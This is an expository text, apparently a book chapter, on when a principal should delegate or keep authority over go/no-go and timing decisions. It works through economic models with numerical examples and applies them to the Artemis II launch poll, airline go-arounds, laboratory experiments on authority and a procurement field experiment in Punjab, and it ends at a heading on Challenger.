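In a go/no-go decision, the principal can't compromise by sending slightly fewer troops than the subordinate asked for. In *Accept or Reject*, Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014) studied how this changes the choice between advice and delegation. In their model, an operation is either sound or bad, and the subordinate has imperfect information about which. He bears the same loss as the principal if a bad operation goes ahead, but he gets an extra benefit b, his bias, from a sound one.

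The readings run from 0 to 1, and high ones are more common when the operation is sound. The chance of a reading above some cutoff t is 1 − t² for a sound operation and (1 − t)² for a bad one. Take the earlier stakes, a gain of 100 and a loss of 300, and suppose that the operation is sound with probability 0.6. Without any advice the principal would hold, because going would be worth 60 − 120 = −60. If the operation goes ahead only on readings above t, its average value to her is

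60(1 − t²) − 120(1 − t)²

This is highest at t = 0.667. A reading of exactly 0.667 raises the probability that the operation is sound from 0.6 to 0.75, which is the threshold for these stakes. If she could see the reading herself, she would use this cutoff and get 20 on average.

The subordinate values a sound operation at 100 + b, where b is his bias, so he launches on weaker evidence. His cutoff is 200/(300 + b). With a bias of 50, he launches on any reading above 0.571, and the principal gets 18.4. The table shows how the results change as his bias grows.

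| Subordinate's bias | His cutoff | Bad operations that go ahead (false go) | Sound operations that he stops (false stop) | Principal's payoff if she delegates | Principal's payoff if she takes advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 11% | 44% | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.571 | 18% | 33% | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 25% | 25% | 15 | 15 |
| 200 | 0.400 | 36% | 16% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 0.333 | 44% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
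| 500 | 0.250 | 56% | 6% | −11.3 | 0 |

(The error rates in the last row apply if she delegates. If she keeps the decision she ignores him and always holds.)

Advice and delegation give the same result up to a bias of 300. The subordinate could describe his reading in detail, but because the principal can only go or hold, the subordinate would choose whichever description produced the answer he wanted. His advice therefore amounts to "go" or "hold".

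Suppose his bias is 50 and he says go. The principal knows that he says this on some readings between 0.571 and 0.667, when she would rather hold. She can't tell those cases from the rest, but the operation is sound in 85 per cent of all the cases where he says go. That is above her threshold of 75 per cent, so she follows him. If he says hold, the probability that the operation is sound falls to 37.5 per cent, and she holds. She follows him either way, so the outcome is the same as if she had delegated the decision to him.

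A larger bias makes "go" less informative. At a bias of 300, hearing "go" raises the probability only to 75 per cent, where going is worth no more to her than holding, so his advice is worth nothing. If his bias is any larger, she ignores him and no operation goes ahead, which hurts him too. Garfagnini and colleagues point out that such a subordinate would gain if he could credibly commit to acting as though his bias were exactly 300.

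Whether advice is believable also depends on the principal's initial belief. If she had thought the operation sound with probability 0.8, she would have gone ahead without advice. A subordinate keen to go, such as an engineer known to want a launch, would then be believable whenever he said hold, however large his bias, because only very poor readings would make him say it.

Dessein's result fails here because bias has a different effect. In the troop example, the principal corrects for the subordinate's bias and ends up with vague information. When the decision is yes or no, the subordinate gets his own way, within limits, which leads to extra false gos. Delegation can't improve the decision by recovering detail lost in his advice, because that detail wouldn't have affected a yes-or-no choice.

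### When the principal has information of her own

In most real operations the principal knows something too, so Garfagnini and colleagues also consider a principal who has her own reading, independent of the subordinate's and equally good. The figures below use the same stakes and prior, with a bias of 50.

| Arrangement | False go | False stop | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She delegates whatever her own reading | 18.4% | 32.7% | 18.4 |
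| She decides on her own reading alone | 11.1% | 44.4% | 20.0 |
| Both must vote to go | 11.4% | 33.5% | 26.2 |
| She delegates only when her own reading is inconclusive | 11.3% | 30.7% | 28.0 |
| She hears "go" or "hold", then decides | 11.3% | 30.7% | 28.0 |
| She hears one of three grades of advice, then decides | 11.3% | 29.5% | 28.8 |
| She sees both readings | 9.0% | 27.4% | 32.7 |

Delegating the decision to him regardless of her own reading is now the worst arrangement, because it discards half the information. She would do better to decide without consulting him.

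Suppose she keeps the decision and he can say only "go" or "hold". If he says go, she goes ahead when her own reading is above 0.472. If he says hold, she needs a reading above 0.894. His advice therefore matters only when her reading is between those two figures. He knows this, and readings in that range are generally fairly favorable, so he says go whenever his own reading is above 0.382, although he would require 0.571 if he were deciding alone. She allows for this, which is why she still overrules a "go" when her own reading is below 0.472.

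She could get the same result by keeping the decision when her reading is very good or very bad and delegating it otherwise. When she delegates, the subordinate can infer that her reading was in the middle, and he chooses the same cutoff. So simple advice is only as good as this conditional delegation.

The advantage of keeping authority comes from richer advice. If the advice has three grades, say "go", "doubtful" and "hold", then "doubtful" makes her require stronger evidence of her own before launching than "go" would, but weaker evidence than "hold" would. The middle grade was useless when she had no information of her own to combine it with, but now it raises her payoff slightly, from 28.0 to 28.8. A larger bias would make the grades less precise.

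Unanimous voting does worse for two reasons. First, she cannot go without him, even when her own reading is excellent. Second, his vote to go takes effect only if she has also voted to go, which implies that her reading is better than middling. He is the biased one of the two, and this makes him willing to vote to go on a weaker reading of his own than under advice, so his cutoff drops to 0.296.

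Garfagnini and colleagues also show that the principal could do better still by committing in advance to follow advice more often than she would later want to. In their numerical example, which uses different stakes, this raises the subordinate's cutoff from 0.25 to about 0.34. He becomes more careful because his "go" now leads to a launch even in some cases where her own reading is bad. Such a commitment is hard to keep, though, when her reading is bad and a crew is waiting on the pad.

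### What happens when many people have a veto

Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a hierarchy if a project has to pass every level, and a polyarchy if several people can each approve it on their own. In the 1984 working paper version of their study, they thought the conditions favouring polyarchies were more plausible. But they were comparing whole economic systems, in which a good project that one firm turns down may find a backer elsewhere. A rocket has one launch team, and a false go may kill the crew, so the case for making several people agree is much stronger.

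When a launch requires unanimous agreement, adding people makes it more likely that a sound launch will be stopped. Suppose each of twenty controllers wrongly objects to 2 per cent of sound launches. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody objects to a sound launch is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so the team stops about 33 per cent of sound launches.

Requiring two objections to stop the launch would cut that figure to 6 per cent. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* looks for the best level of consensus in this way, and *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that the two extremes, requiring everyone to agree or letting any one member approve, are usually inefficient. Both papers assume that the members judge the same project. But in a launch team, one person may watch the fuel valves and another the batteries. A leaking valve may show on only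 one person's screen, and a rule requiring two objections would then ignore the only person who knew about the leak.

When every controller must agree to a launch, correlated errors reduce the number of sound launches the team wrongly stops. If all twenty controllers relied on one data feed and made every mistake together, they would wrongly stop only 2 per cent of sound launches. If half of each controller's 2 per cent error rate came from a shared fault and the rest from separate ones, the team would wrongly stop about 19 per cent.

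Shared sources of information also make the poll less safe. If each controller has a one-in-five chance of noticing a fault, twenty independent controllers will all miss it about 1 per cent of the time. If they are all reading the same gauge, they will all miss it 80 per cent of the time. The poll would sound the same in both cases, with twenty people saying go.

A further problem arises when each person relies on the others. Suppose twenty people want exactly what the principal wants, and each has an independent reading like those in the model above. Someone deciding alone would say go only on a reading above 0.667. But when all twenty must agree, one person's "go" matters only if the other nineteen have also said go, which is very strong evidence that the operation is sound. Each person will then sensibly object only to readings below about 0.08. A controller with a reading at that threshold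 would say go even though, on his own evidence alone, the chance of a sound operation is 12 per cent.

If the readings are independent, the group's payoff is about 48, because twenty weak objections together stop most bad operations. If the readings all came from one source and nobody realised it, the same people would let through 84 per cent of bad operations, and the payoff would fall to about −42. It therefore helps to have each controller judge his own system as if nobody else were checking, and to find out which controllers share a source.

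### The Artemis II launch poll

NASA's Artemis II mission, which sent four astronauts around the Moon, launched from Florida on 1 April 2026. The poll in the last minutes before launch was one of several decisions, and different people took part at each stage.

At the Artemis II flight readiness review in March, engineering teams, mission managers and flight operations leaders judged whether the rocket, spacecraft and ground systems were ready (Dicht, *Artemis II Passes Flight Readiness Review*). The teams polled "go" with some work still to finish before the rocket moved to the pad (256 Today, *NASA officials say Artemis II remains on track for April launch*). Shortly before the countdown began, a mission management team under John Honeycutt met, and NASA then announced that the mission was go for launch (SpacePolicyOnline, *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting*, 2026).

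The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, was due to hold another poll at 7.34 on launch morning, before the team began to load more than 700,000 gallons of liquid oxygen and hydrogen. Rawlins, writing for FOX Weather, called this the point when a countdown becomes a real launch attempt. Fuelling is dangerous and takes hours, so it made sense to ask separately whether to start.

That afternoon a battery in the launch abort system, which can pull the crew's capsule away from a failing rocket, showed a temperature outside its permitted range. The team had to find out whether the battery or the sensor was at fault. In its live coverage, SpacePolicyOnline (2026) reported that the controllers were working on the problem at 5.45 p.m. and had concluded by 6.05 that the sensor was wrong. They still had other work to finish, so they held the clock at ten minutes before launch. Blackwell-Thompson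 then took the final poll, and the answer was go.

A launch poll is a roll call in which people responsible for different parts of the operation each answer "go" or "no go". The crew answer too. Newsday reported that the mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, said they were "go for launch". According to NASA's log for the day, an automatic sequencer had control by 6.25 p.m. It pressurised the fuel tanks, switched control to the rocket's computers and ran final health checks across thousands of sensors. The rocket lifted off at 6.35, eleven minutes later than planned.

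The discussion before the poll makes the process much closer to advice in several grades than to the unanimous vote it resembles, which did worse than advice in the model. The controllers had been discussing the battery for some time before the roll call, so the launch director could hear that a reading was out of range, that the team suspected the sensor, and later that they were satisfied. The roll call at the end checks for remaining objections. However, the process helps only people included in it, and the engineers who advised against launching the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 were not on the roll.

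The 33 per cent figure also overstates the harm that twenty vetoes would do here. The Artemis team had a two-hour launch window, so a mistaken "no go" early in it might delay the launch by a few minutes while somebody checked a sensor, although one near the end could prevent a launch that day.

The launch left open whether the crew would go on to the Moon. They first circled the Earth, and the mission management team held another poll before the engine burn that would send them there, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Day 2* (2026). By then the managers could judge the spacecraft by its performance in orbit, which nobody could have known on the pad.

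## Why launching and aborting call for different arrangements

A launch team that holds at noon can still go at one o'clock, and a control centre that lets a mission continue can still abort it later. The principal therefore has to choose when to act, whereas the models of advice so far treat a go/no-go decision as one choice at one moment. Her adviser may be biased towards acting sooner or later than she would. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) showed that the direction of this bias largely determines whether she should keep the decision.

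### Why a late adviser is easier to believe

Their example is an oil company deciding when to drill. Head office can see the oil price X but doesn't know how much oil, θ, a well contains. The regional manager does. Drilling costs I, so the company gets

θX − I

and the manager gets the same plus b, his bias. He therefore chooses as if drilling cost I − b. If I is 1 and b is 0.25, he wants to drill at a price 25 per cent below the one head office would wait for. If b is −0.25, perhaps because drilling means more work for him, he holds out for a price 25 per cent above it.

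The manager who prefers to drill late says "wait" until the price reaches the level he wants, and then says "drill". Head office can now work out how much oil there is, and realises it should have drilled earlier. It can't go back, and waiting longer would make things worse, so it drills at once. Since honest advice gets the manager the timing he wants, he has no reason to lie.

A manager who prefers to drill early cannot get his way by saying "drill" at the moment he likes best, because head office then works out how much oil there is and waits for its own preferred price. Head office can therefore believe only vague advice from him, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. In the version of their own model that Grenadier and colleagues could solve most fully, head office gains no more from talking to such a manager throughout than from one report at the start.

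### The example in numbers

An appendix to the paper leaves out prices and keeps only time. The best moment to act is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 (hours into an operation, say). The principal's loss is the square of the gap between that moment and the time she acts. The subordinate knows the best moment from the start, but he wants to act 7.5 minutes late or early.

Suppose he prefers to act late. If she delegates, he is an eighth of an hour late every time, and the loss is (1/8)² = 0.0156.

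If she keeps the decision and he advises her throughout, she follows him until 1⅞, then acts even if he is still saying "wait". By then his silence has told her that the best moment lies between 1¾ and 2. The middle of that range is 1⅞, so acting immediately is her best guess. Three times in four, the best moment comes before 1¾ and she acts an eighth of an hour late. Otherwise she acts at 1⅞, and her average squared error is the width of the remaining range squared, divided by 12. Her mean loss is

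¾ × (1/8)² + ¼ × (¼)²/12 = 0.0117 + 0.0013 = 0.0130

If he could report only once, at the start, he could credibly tell her only whether the best moment was before or after 1¼. She would act in the middle of whichever range he named, for a loss of

(¼³ + ¾³)/12 = 0.0365

(The appendix gives this split for the early bias and its mirror image, at 1¾, for the late one. They seem to have changed places, but the loss is the same.)

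Now suppose the adviser prefers to act early. With advice alone, the smallest possible loss is again 0.0365, even if he and the principal talk throughout. Delegation reduces the loss to 0.0156, because he always acts an eighth of an hour early. The principal can reduce it further, to the same 0.0130 as with the late adviser, by telling him not to act before 1⅛. This limit matters only when the best moment falls between 1 and 1¼, and he then acts in the middle of that range.

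| Arrangement | Subordinate wants to act 7.5 minutes late | Subordinate wants to act 7.5 minutes early |
|---|---|---|
| One report at the start | 0.0365 (11.5 minutes) | 0.0365 (11.5 minutes) |
| Advice throughout, principal decides | 0.0130 (6.8 minutes) | 0.0365 (11.5 minutes) |
| Delegation | 0.0156 (7.5 minutes) | 0.0156 (7.5 minutes) |
| Delegation with a limit | 0.0130 (6.8 minutes), "no later than 1⅞" | 0.0130 (6.8 minutes), "not before 1⅛" |

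The losses are computed from the example, since the paper gives only the timings. The figures in brackets are the square roots of the losses, converted to minutes, and show the typical error.

Limits on the subordinate's discretion matter more when his bias is larger. If he wanted to act 18 minutes early, the principal would lose 0.09 under plain delegation, more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring him and acting at 1½. If she delegated but told him not to act before 1.3, she would lose 0.054.

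Delegation with a limit means handing over authority for part of the time. If the subordinate is biased toward acting early, the principal keeps the decision until a set point and then gives it to him. If he is biased toward acting late, he has the decision from the start and she takes it back at a set point. Grenadier and colleagues show that the right set point gives her as good a result as any timing rule she could commit to without paying him. With a late-biased subordinate, she can get the same result by keeping authority and listening to his advice. In the working paper that preceded the article, Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) concluded that it is never optimal to delegate a plant closure but may be optimal to delegate a product launch.

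Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, found a related pattern in trials whose prospects become clearer as they run. In her model, the subordinate values successes more than the principal does, so he wants to continue longer. The best rule gives him full freedom if he starts out pessimistic and restricts him if he starts out optimistic. Grenadier and colleagues note that the principal would still want to keep to this rule later, but not if the subordinate prefers to experiment less than the principal does.

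### Eager crews and frightened ones

A crew eager to fly wants to launch earlier than the principal would (an early bias) and, once the mission is under way, to abort later (a late bias). On this theory, the principal should let the crew choose when to launch after some earliest time, but should keep the authority to abort and use it after listening to the crew's advice.

Fear of blame can reverse both biases. A crew that expects punishment for an accident but none for a delay will launch too late and abort too soon. The principal should then keep the launch decision, because by the time such a crew says "go", she will already wish she had launched. She might delegate the abort decision, with a limit to stop the crew giving up too early. If the crew expects more trouble for a lost mission than for a near miss, the original biases return. Grenadier and Wang's model of investment decisions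 that owners leave to managers also predicts that managers will wait longer than the owners want.

The case for letting an eager crew choose the moment of launch is weaker than the case for keeping control of the abort. In the appendix example, there is always a right moment to act, so the only possible mistake is acting too early or too late. But a rocket with a cracked tank shouldn't fly at any time that day. When the question is whether to launch at all, the earlier yes-or-no model is a better guide, and delegation had no advantage in that model.

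The principal must also be able to leave the subordinate alone. After delegating, she will be tempted to overrule an eager subordinate who acts sooner than she would like. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) analyses this temptation in a model where people wait for news before choosing between a safe option and a risky one. Under some conditions, she gains by giving the decision to an intermediary who values the safe option slightly less than she does. His bias is small enough that she won't want to overrule him.

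Delegating the launch is less useful when the crew can show evidence instead of just giving an opinion. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a subordinate who controls what information the principal receives. If he wants her to act early, he ends up disclosing everything at once, which hurts him. If he strongly wants her to wait, he releases the information gradually. So a launch director who can see the crew's instrument readings has less reason to hand over the decision, while a control centre that relies on a reluctant crew for its data may get it too slowly.

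An independent source of information can reduce the delay caused by an adviser who prefers to act late. Grenadier and colleagues extended their model so that the principal might learn the truth on her own at any moment. If she does, she can act without waiting for the adviser. He also speaks up sooner, because he gains less by stalling when she may find out anyway.

### Pilots who land when they should go around

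Airline pilots provide the best evidence of a late bias towards stopping. An approach is "stable" if, by a set height, the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land. If it isn't, airline rules normally require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away to try again. A go-around usually takes a few extra minutes and some fuel, much less than is lost by abandoning a space mission.

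Pilots seldom go around when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, collected earlier industry figures. In those figures, 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches were unstable, and crews continued 95 to 97 per cent of these to a landing. At those rates, 35 to 40 of every thousand approaches would be unstable, and only one or two of those would end in a go-around.

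The project also surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had recently both gone around and landed from an unstable approach were randomly assigned to recall one event or the other. On a six-point scale, agreement that they should not have made that decision averaged 4.15 among pilots recalling a landing and 1.43 among those recalling a go-around. The two groups were about equally confident that they could fly a go-around, so confidence doesn't seem to explain the difference. But the pilots who landed had judged the situation much less risky, rating it 2.36, compared with 4.20 for those who went around. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from underestimating the danger.

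Fear of reprimand should, if anything, push pilots towards going around. Across the survey's groups, 43 to 50 per cent of pilots said their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, while 3 to 7 per cent said it reprimanded them for going around. Peer pressure had more influence on pilots who landed than on those who went around, although even the pilots who landed rated it low.

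The figures don't show that 95 per cent of these landings were mistakes. Pilots in the survey said the criteria were unrealistic, and Blajev and Curtis thought existing guidance might demand go-arounds when the risk was very low. Flight crews also report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. But the later regret is hard to explain if the rules were simply too strict. A couple of airlines reported that their crews followed the policy nearly 100 per cent of the time, so the usual rate isn't inevitable.

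Newer but less complete evidence supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority issued a safety notice, *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing*, after its reports and operators' data showed a rise in such landings. The regulator said that continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. The notice doesn't give the underlying rate or compare the risk of landing with the risk of going around, which is the comparison a pilot needs. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still puts the share of unstable approaches ending in a go-around at 3 to 5 per cent, but doesn't date the figure.

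Estimates of how often unstable approaches contribute to accidents also vary. The regulator cites historical Flight Safety Foundation data in which they were a factor in 66 per cent of approach and landing accidents. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives 26 per cent for 2016 to 2020.

The Civil Aviation Authority leaves final authority with the aircraft's commander, and tells operators to support crews who go around and never to penalise them. If pilots are biased towards stopping late, the timing model seems to imply that somebody on the ground should order go-arounds on the pilots' advice. But the model's assumptions explain why the regulator is probably right.

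### If the bias is unknown, or the crew can act alone

The model assumes that the principal knows whether her subordinate is biased toward acting early or late. If she thinks he is equally likely to be 7.5 minutes early or late, his advice to "act now" comes at the right time on average, and she has no reason to wait. This fails near the start and end of the period, when the timing of his advice would reveal his bias. If she puts the chance of an early bias at three in four, she will want to wait 3.75 minutes, and an eager subordinate will start advising her to act earlier to offset the wait.

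Correcting for the wrong bias is worse than not correcting at all. Suppose the principal believes that a crew calls for aborts 7.5 minutes too soon, so she waits 7.5 minutes after each call. If the crew in fact calls 7.5 minutes too late, the abort comes 15 minutes late and the loss is 0.0625, four times what it would have been if she had acted on the call immediately.

The principal must also be able to act without the subordinate and to prevent the subordinate from acting alone. A control centre can't enforce an abort deadline if only the crew can carry out the abort. This raises the loss only from 0.0130 to 0.0156 if the crew wants to stop 7.5 minutes late, but from 0.054 to 0.09 if it wants to stop 18 minutes late. Likewise, an eager crew that can launch by itself could ignore a "not before" limit.

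### When the order takes time to arrive

The assumption that matters most for aborts is that advice and orders arrive instantly. A delay does no harm if the subordinate knows in advance when the mission should stop, because he can send his advice earlier. But often he learns that it should stop only when the moment has come, as when a tank begins to leak or a gust throws an aircraft off its path. Escobar and Zhang (2020), in *Delegating Learning*, also drop the assumption that the subordinate is informed from the start, and find that the principal then has to trade off getting more information against acting on it promptly.

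Suppose that the crew wants to abort 7.5 minutes late, and that five minutes pass between its message to the control centre and the arrival of the order. The crew calls 2.5 minutes after the right moment, so the order arrives 7.5 minutes late. The abort would have been just as late with an instant link, because the crew would have stalled for five minutes longer before calling.

With a delay of 15 minutes, the order comes 15 minutes late even if the crew calls immediately. The control centre can limit the damage by setting its own latest time for an abort, which becomes earlier as the delay grows. If the delay is d hours, and d is between an eighth and a half, the centre's mean loss is

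d² − (4/3)d³

The table gives the square root of the loss, in minutes, for each arrangement.

| Delay between advice and order | Centre decides on the crew's advice | Crew decides | Crew decides, but must abort by 1⅞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7.5 minutes | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 15 minutes | 12.2 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 30 minutes | 17.3 | 7.5 | 6.8 |

Once the delay exceeds about 8.3 minutes, the centre does better to let the crew decide, even without a deadline. If the centre can set a deadline that the crew will keep, it should delegate once the delay exceeds 7.5 minutes, which is how long the crew likes to put things off. The choice therefore depends on how the delay compares with the crew's reluctance. A ten-minute delay would be tolerable if the crew were inclined to stall for twenty minutes, but far too long if it were inclined to stall for two.

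An airliner's crew has seconds, not minutes, to decide whether to abort a landing. The pilots in the go-around survey made their decisions at average heights of 713 to 843 feet, depending on the group. An aircraft on a stable final approach normally descends at no more than 1,000 feet a minute, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *GM1 CAT.OP.MPA.115(a) Approach flight techniques*. At that rate, the crew would have 43 to 51 seconds before reaching the ground. If someone at the airline's headquarters took 30 seconds to hear the pilots, understand the situation and reply, the aircraft would descend another 500 feet. The pilots therefore have to make the decision to go around themselves, even if they tend to make it late.

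## Formal authority and real authority

An airline captain deciding whether to go around has both the right to decide and effective control over the decision. In many operations, the right and the control belong to different people. A launch official may have the right to stop a countdown but know so little about the boosters that he approves whatever the booster managers recommend. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. Their model explains how a principal can keep formal authority while losing real authority, and why she may be better off as a result.

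### Two people who can both learn

A principal and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects that look alike at first, or do nothing. Some projects are so bad that neither person would choose a project at random. Each person can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and that effort reveals either everything or nothing.

- E is the probability that the principal learns the truth, and e is the probability that the subordinate does.
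- B is the principal's gain from the project she likes best, and b is the subordinate's gain from the one he likes best.
- α is the share of B that she can expect if his favourite project goes ahead.
- β is the share of b that he can expect if hers does.
- g_P(E) and g_A(e) are what their efforts cost them.

If the principal keeps formal authority, their payoffs are

Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

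Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

With probability E, the principal knows the projects and picks her own favourite, overruling the agent if he wanted another. If she has learned nothing but he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because her expected benefit from it, αB, is better than nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. The agent then has real authority, although the principal could still refuse.

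If she delegates, the payoffs become

Principal: eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

Subordinate: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

Now an informed subordinate always gets his favourite. Her knowledge matters only when he has none, in which case he accepts her suggestion.

Suppose E is 0.5 and β is 0.6. If she can overrule him, learning helps him only in the half of cases where she is uninformed, so his return to learning is (1 − 0.5)b, or 0.5b. If she can't overrule him, learning always gives him b, but without it he would still expect 0.5 × 0.6b = 0.3b from her suggestions, so his return is 0.7b. Delegation therefore gives him more reason to learn, even though his pay and his interest in the project are the same.

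The effect on the principal depends on how much she already knows. In the table, α is 0.9 and the subordinate's cost of learning is ½be², an invented formula that makes his chance of learning equal to his return divided by b. The principal's chance of learning is fixed, as if it came from past experience, and the payoffs leave out any cost she bears.

| Chance that the principal knows | Chance that he learns if she keeps authority | Chance that he learns if she delegates | Her payoff if she keeps authority | Her payoff if she delegates |
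|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.90B | 0.90B |
| 20% | 80% | 88% | 0.78B | 0.82B |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.73B | 0.78B |
| 90% | 10% | 46% | 0.91B | 0.90B |

A principal who keeps authority and knows the answer half the time does worse than one who never knows it, because the subordinate expects her to overrule him and stops looking for the answer. If she knows it 90 per cent of the time, she can manage without him. The case for delegating also depends on the two of them wanting similar things. If α were 0.6 and she knew the answer half the time, she would get 0.65B by keeping authority and 0.57B by delegating.

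A superior's formal authority can also discourage her subordinate from telling her what he already knows. Suppose he has early information that would make it easier for her to investigate. He can expect βb if she learns the truth and eb if she doesn't, because she will then approve his proposal whenever he has one. He will share the information only if β is greater than e. A subordinate who is confident of finding a good project, and doubts that his superior would choose one he likes, does better to keep quiet.

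Approving an unexamined proposal makes sense in this model because even the subordinate's preferred project benefits the principal somewhat. A bad rocket launch does serious harm. Aghion and Tirole address that case in a footnote: if some projects would harm the principal and the subordinate has evidence she can check, she should approve his proposal only after he has ruled out the harmful ones. In a launch decision, that means requiring the engineers to show that it is safe to fly.

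### Overload and urgency

A principal with many subordinates has less attention for each. In Aghion and Tirole's extension of the model, each proposal becomes harder to check as she does more checking in total, so every new subordinate makes her less likely to be informed about the others. The others then work harder because they expect her to overrule them less. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best organisation always has an overloaded superior, meaning that the last subordinate hired would lose her money if the others didn't change their behaviour. She couldn't get the same result by promising to check less, because she would want to break the promise as soon as a proposal arrived.

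This benefit carries a serious risk when some proposals are dangerous. Suppose a reviewer can study eight proposals in a day and one in twenty is harmful. If she receives eight, she can catch every harmful one. If she receives eighty, she has the same right to refuse each one but can study only a tenth of them. On an average day, she will catch 0.4 of the four harmful proposals and sign the other 3.6. This is true whether the proposals come from people or from AI agents.

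Urgency has a similar effect. In another extension, the principal starts checking only when the proposal arrives, and the project loses value for every hour it starts late, until at the end of the window it is worth nothing. Let h be the rate at which checking uncovers the truth and T the length of the window. Ignoring interest, she should stop checking and approve when the time left has fallen to

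α / (h(1 − α))

If α is 0.6 and h is 0.5 per hour, an hour of checking has a 39 per cent chance of revealing the truth, and she should stop checking when three hours remain. In a ten-hour window, she would check for up to seven hours and would almost certainly learn the truth. In a four-hour window, she would check for up to one. With three hours or less, she should approve without checking. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it arrives.

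A subordinate whose superior would dislike his project therefore has a reason to submit it late. The superior might treat lateness as a warning and examine the project more closely, but Aghion and Tirole did not work out how the two would then end up behaving.

A superior's checking can motivate a subordinate, although their theory treats it as a discouragement. *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (Orzach and Quist, 2024) changes the model so that the subordinate finds an idea and the superior then investigates it. Suppose an idea benefits each of them by 10 in three cases out of four and harms each by 20 in the fourth. Without checking, it is worth 2.5 to each on average. If the superior has an even chance of spotting the bad case, the average rises to 5, which doubles the subordinate's reason to look for ideas. She discourages him only if she tends to reject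 ideas that would have been good for him. The paper's example is Steve Jobs, who once asked Apple's designers for fifty versions of a cardboard box. The designers nevertheless often said that his interventions motivated them. A launch failure usually harms the engineers as well as their managers, so engineers have good reason to welcome a superior who looks for faults.

### What people do with authority in the laboratory

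Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested Aghion and Tirole's model on 504 people in Zurich, mostly students. In the main game, each principal saw 36 cards. One was face up and gave the principal and a subordinate 10 points each. Of the face-down cards, one gave the principal 40 points, another gave the subordinate 40, and the rest gave nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick a card or give it irrevocably to the subordinate. Both players then spent points on a chance of seeing all the cards, from almost nothing for a 5 per cent chance to 25 points for certainty. The player without authority could recommend a card, and the other player chose.

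Players rubber-stamped recommendations almost exactly as the theory predicts. Those with authority but no information followed the recommendation in 94 to 97 per cent of cases, while those who had information nearly always chose their own favourite card.

The decision to delegate fitted the theory much less well. In two versions of the game, the subordinate's favourite card was worth 35 points to the principal, close enough to the 40 from her own favourite that she should always have delegated. Principals delegated 35.5 per cent of the time in one version and 42.7 per cent in the other. Those who delegated earned 30 and 45 per cent more, respectively, than those who did not. Principals chose whether to delegate, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected their subordinates to work, and given those expectations, most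 of those who kept authority would have earned more by giving it up. In a longer game of 50 rounds with a stronger incentive to delegate, principals still delegated only 56.5 per cent of the time in the second half.

The principals seem to have disliked being overruled. After delegating, a principal who had found her own best card and watched the subordinate choose another was less likely to delegate again than one who had found nothing, although both earned the same from his choice. In a version of the game where principals who delegated could learn nothing, and so could not be overruled, they delegated 67 per cent of the time, against 41 per cent in a comparable game where they could be overruled.

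Players in the subordinate role made no effort at all in between 28 and 54 per cent of their choices, depending on the version of the game, even though a small chance of seeing the cards cost almost nothing. For at least a large minority of subordinates, therefore, leaving authority with the other player weakened initiative more than Aghion and Tirole's equations predict. Players with authority searched more than was profitable.

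Other experiments suggest that people value control for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Holger Herz found that most of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond what it could earn them. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, put this extra value at an average of 17 per cent of the money at stake in the experiment. They use a theoretical model to argue that people at the top hoard authority the most. In their example, a university president who knows little about a professorial appointment could pass the decision to a dean. But the dean may know little too and pass it to the head of a department, who cares least about the rest of the university. The president therefore has less reason to delegate than the dean has, and may make an uninformed choice himself.

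### Procurement officers in Punjab

The players in Zurich risked a few points on choices they would soon repeat, whereas Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021), in *The allocation of authority in organizations*, studied officials spending public money. They worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and studied 600 officers in 26 districts who bought everyday supplies for public offices. A separate government office had to approve the officers' paperwork before they could pay, and it could delay a purchase by asking for more documents.

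The researchers randomly assigned officers to receive more autonomy, bonuses for good performance, both, or neither. Officers with more autonomy received cash they could spend on small purchases without prior approval, and monitors could demand only the documents on a fixed list.

Autonomy alone reduced the prices officers paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger where monitors had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and lowered prices only where monitors did not cause delays. Officers with autonomy also spent more time on procurement, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

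The experiment shows a drawback of keeping authority that their main model leaves out. The monitors were meant to prevent waste and corruption, but some of them caused waste themselves. Taking power away from a monitor who rarely delays anything would save much less. The officers could also be judged by comparing what they paid for similar goods, but a decision to launch a crew allows no such comparison.

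### The launch of Challenger, January 1986

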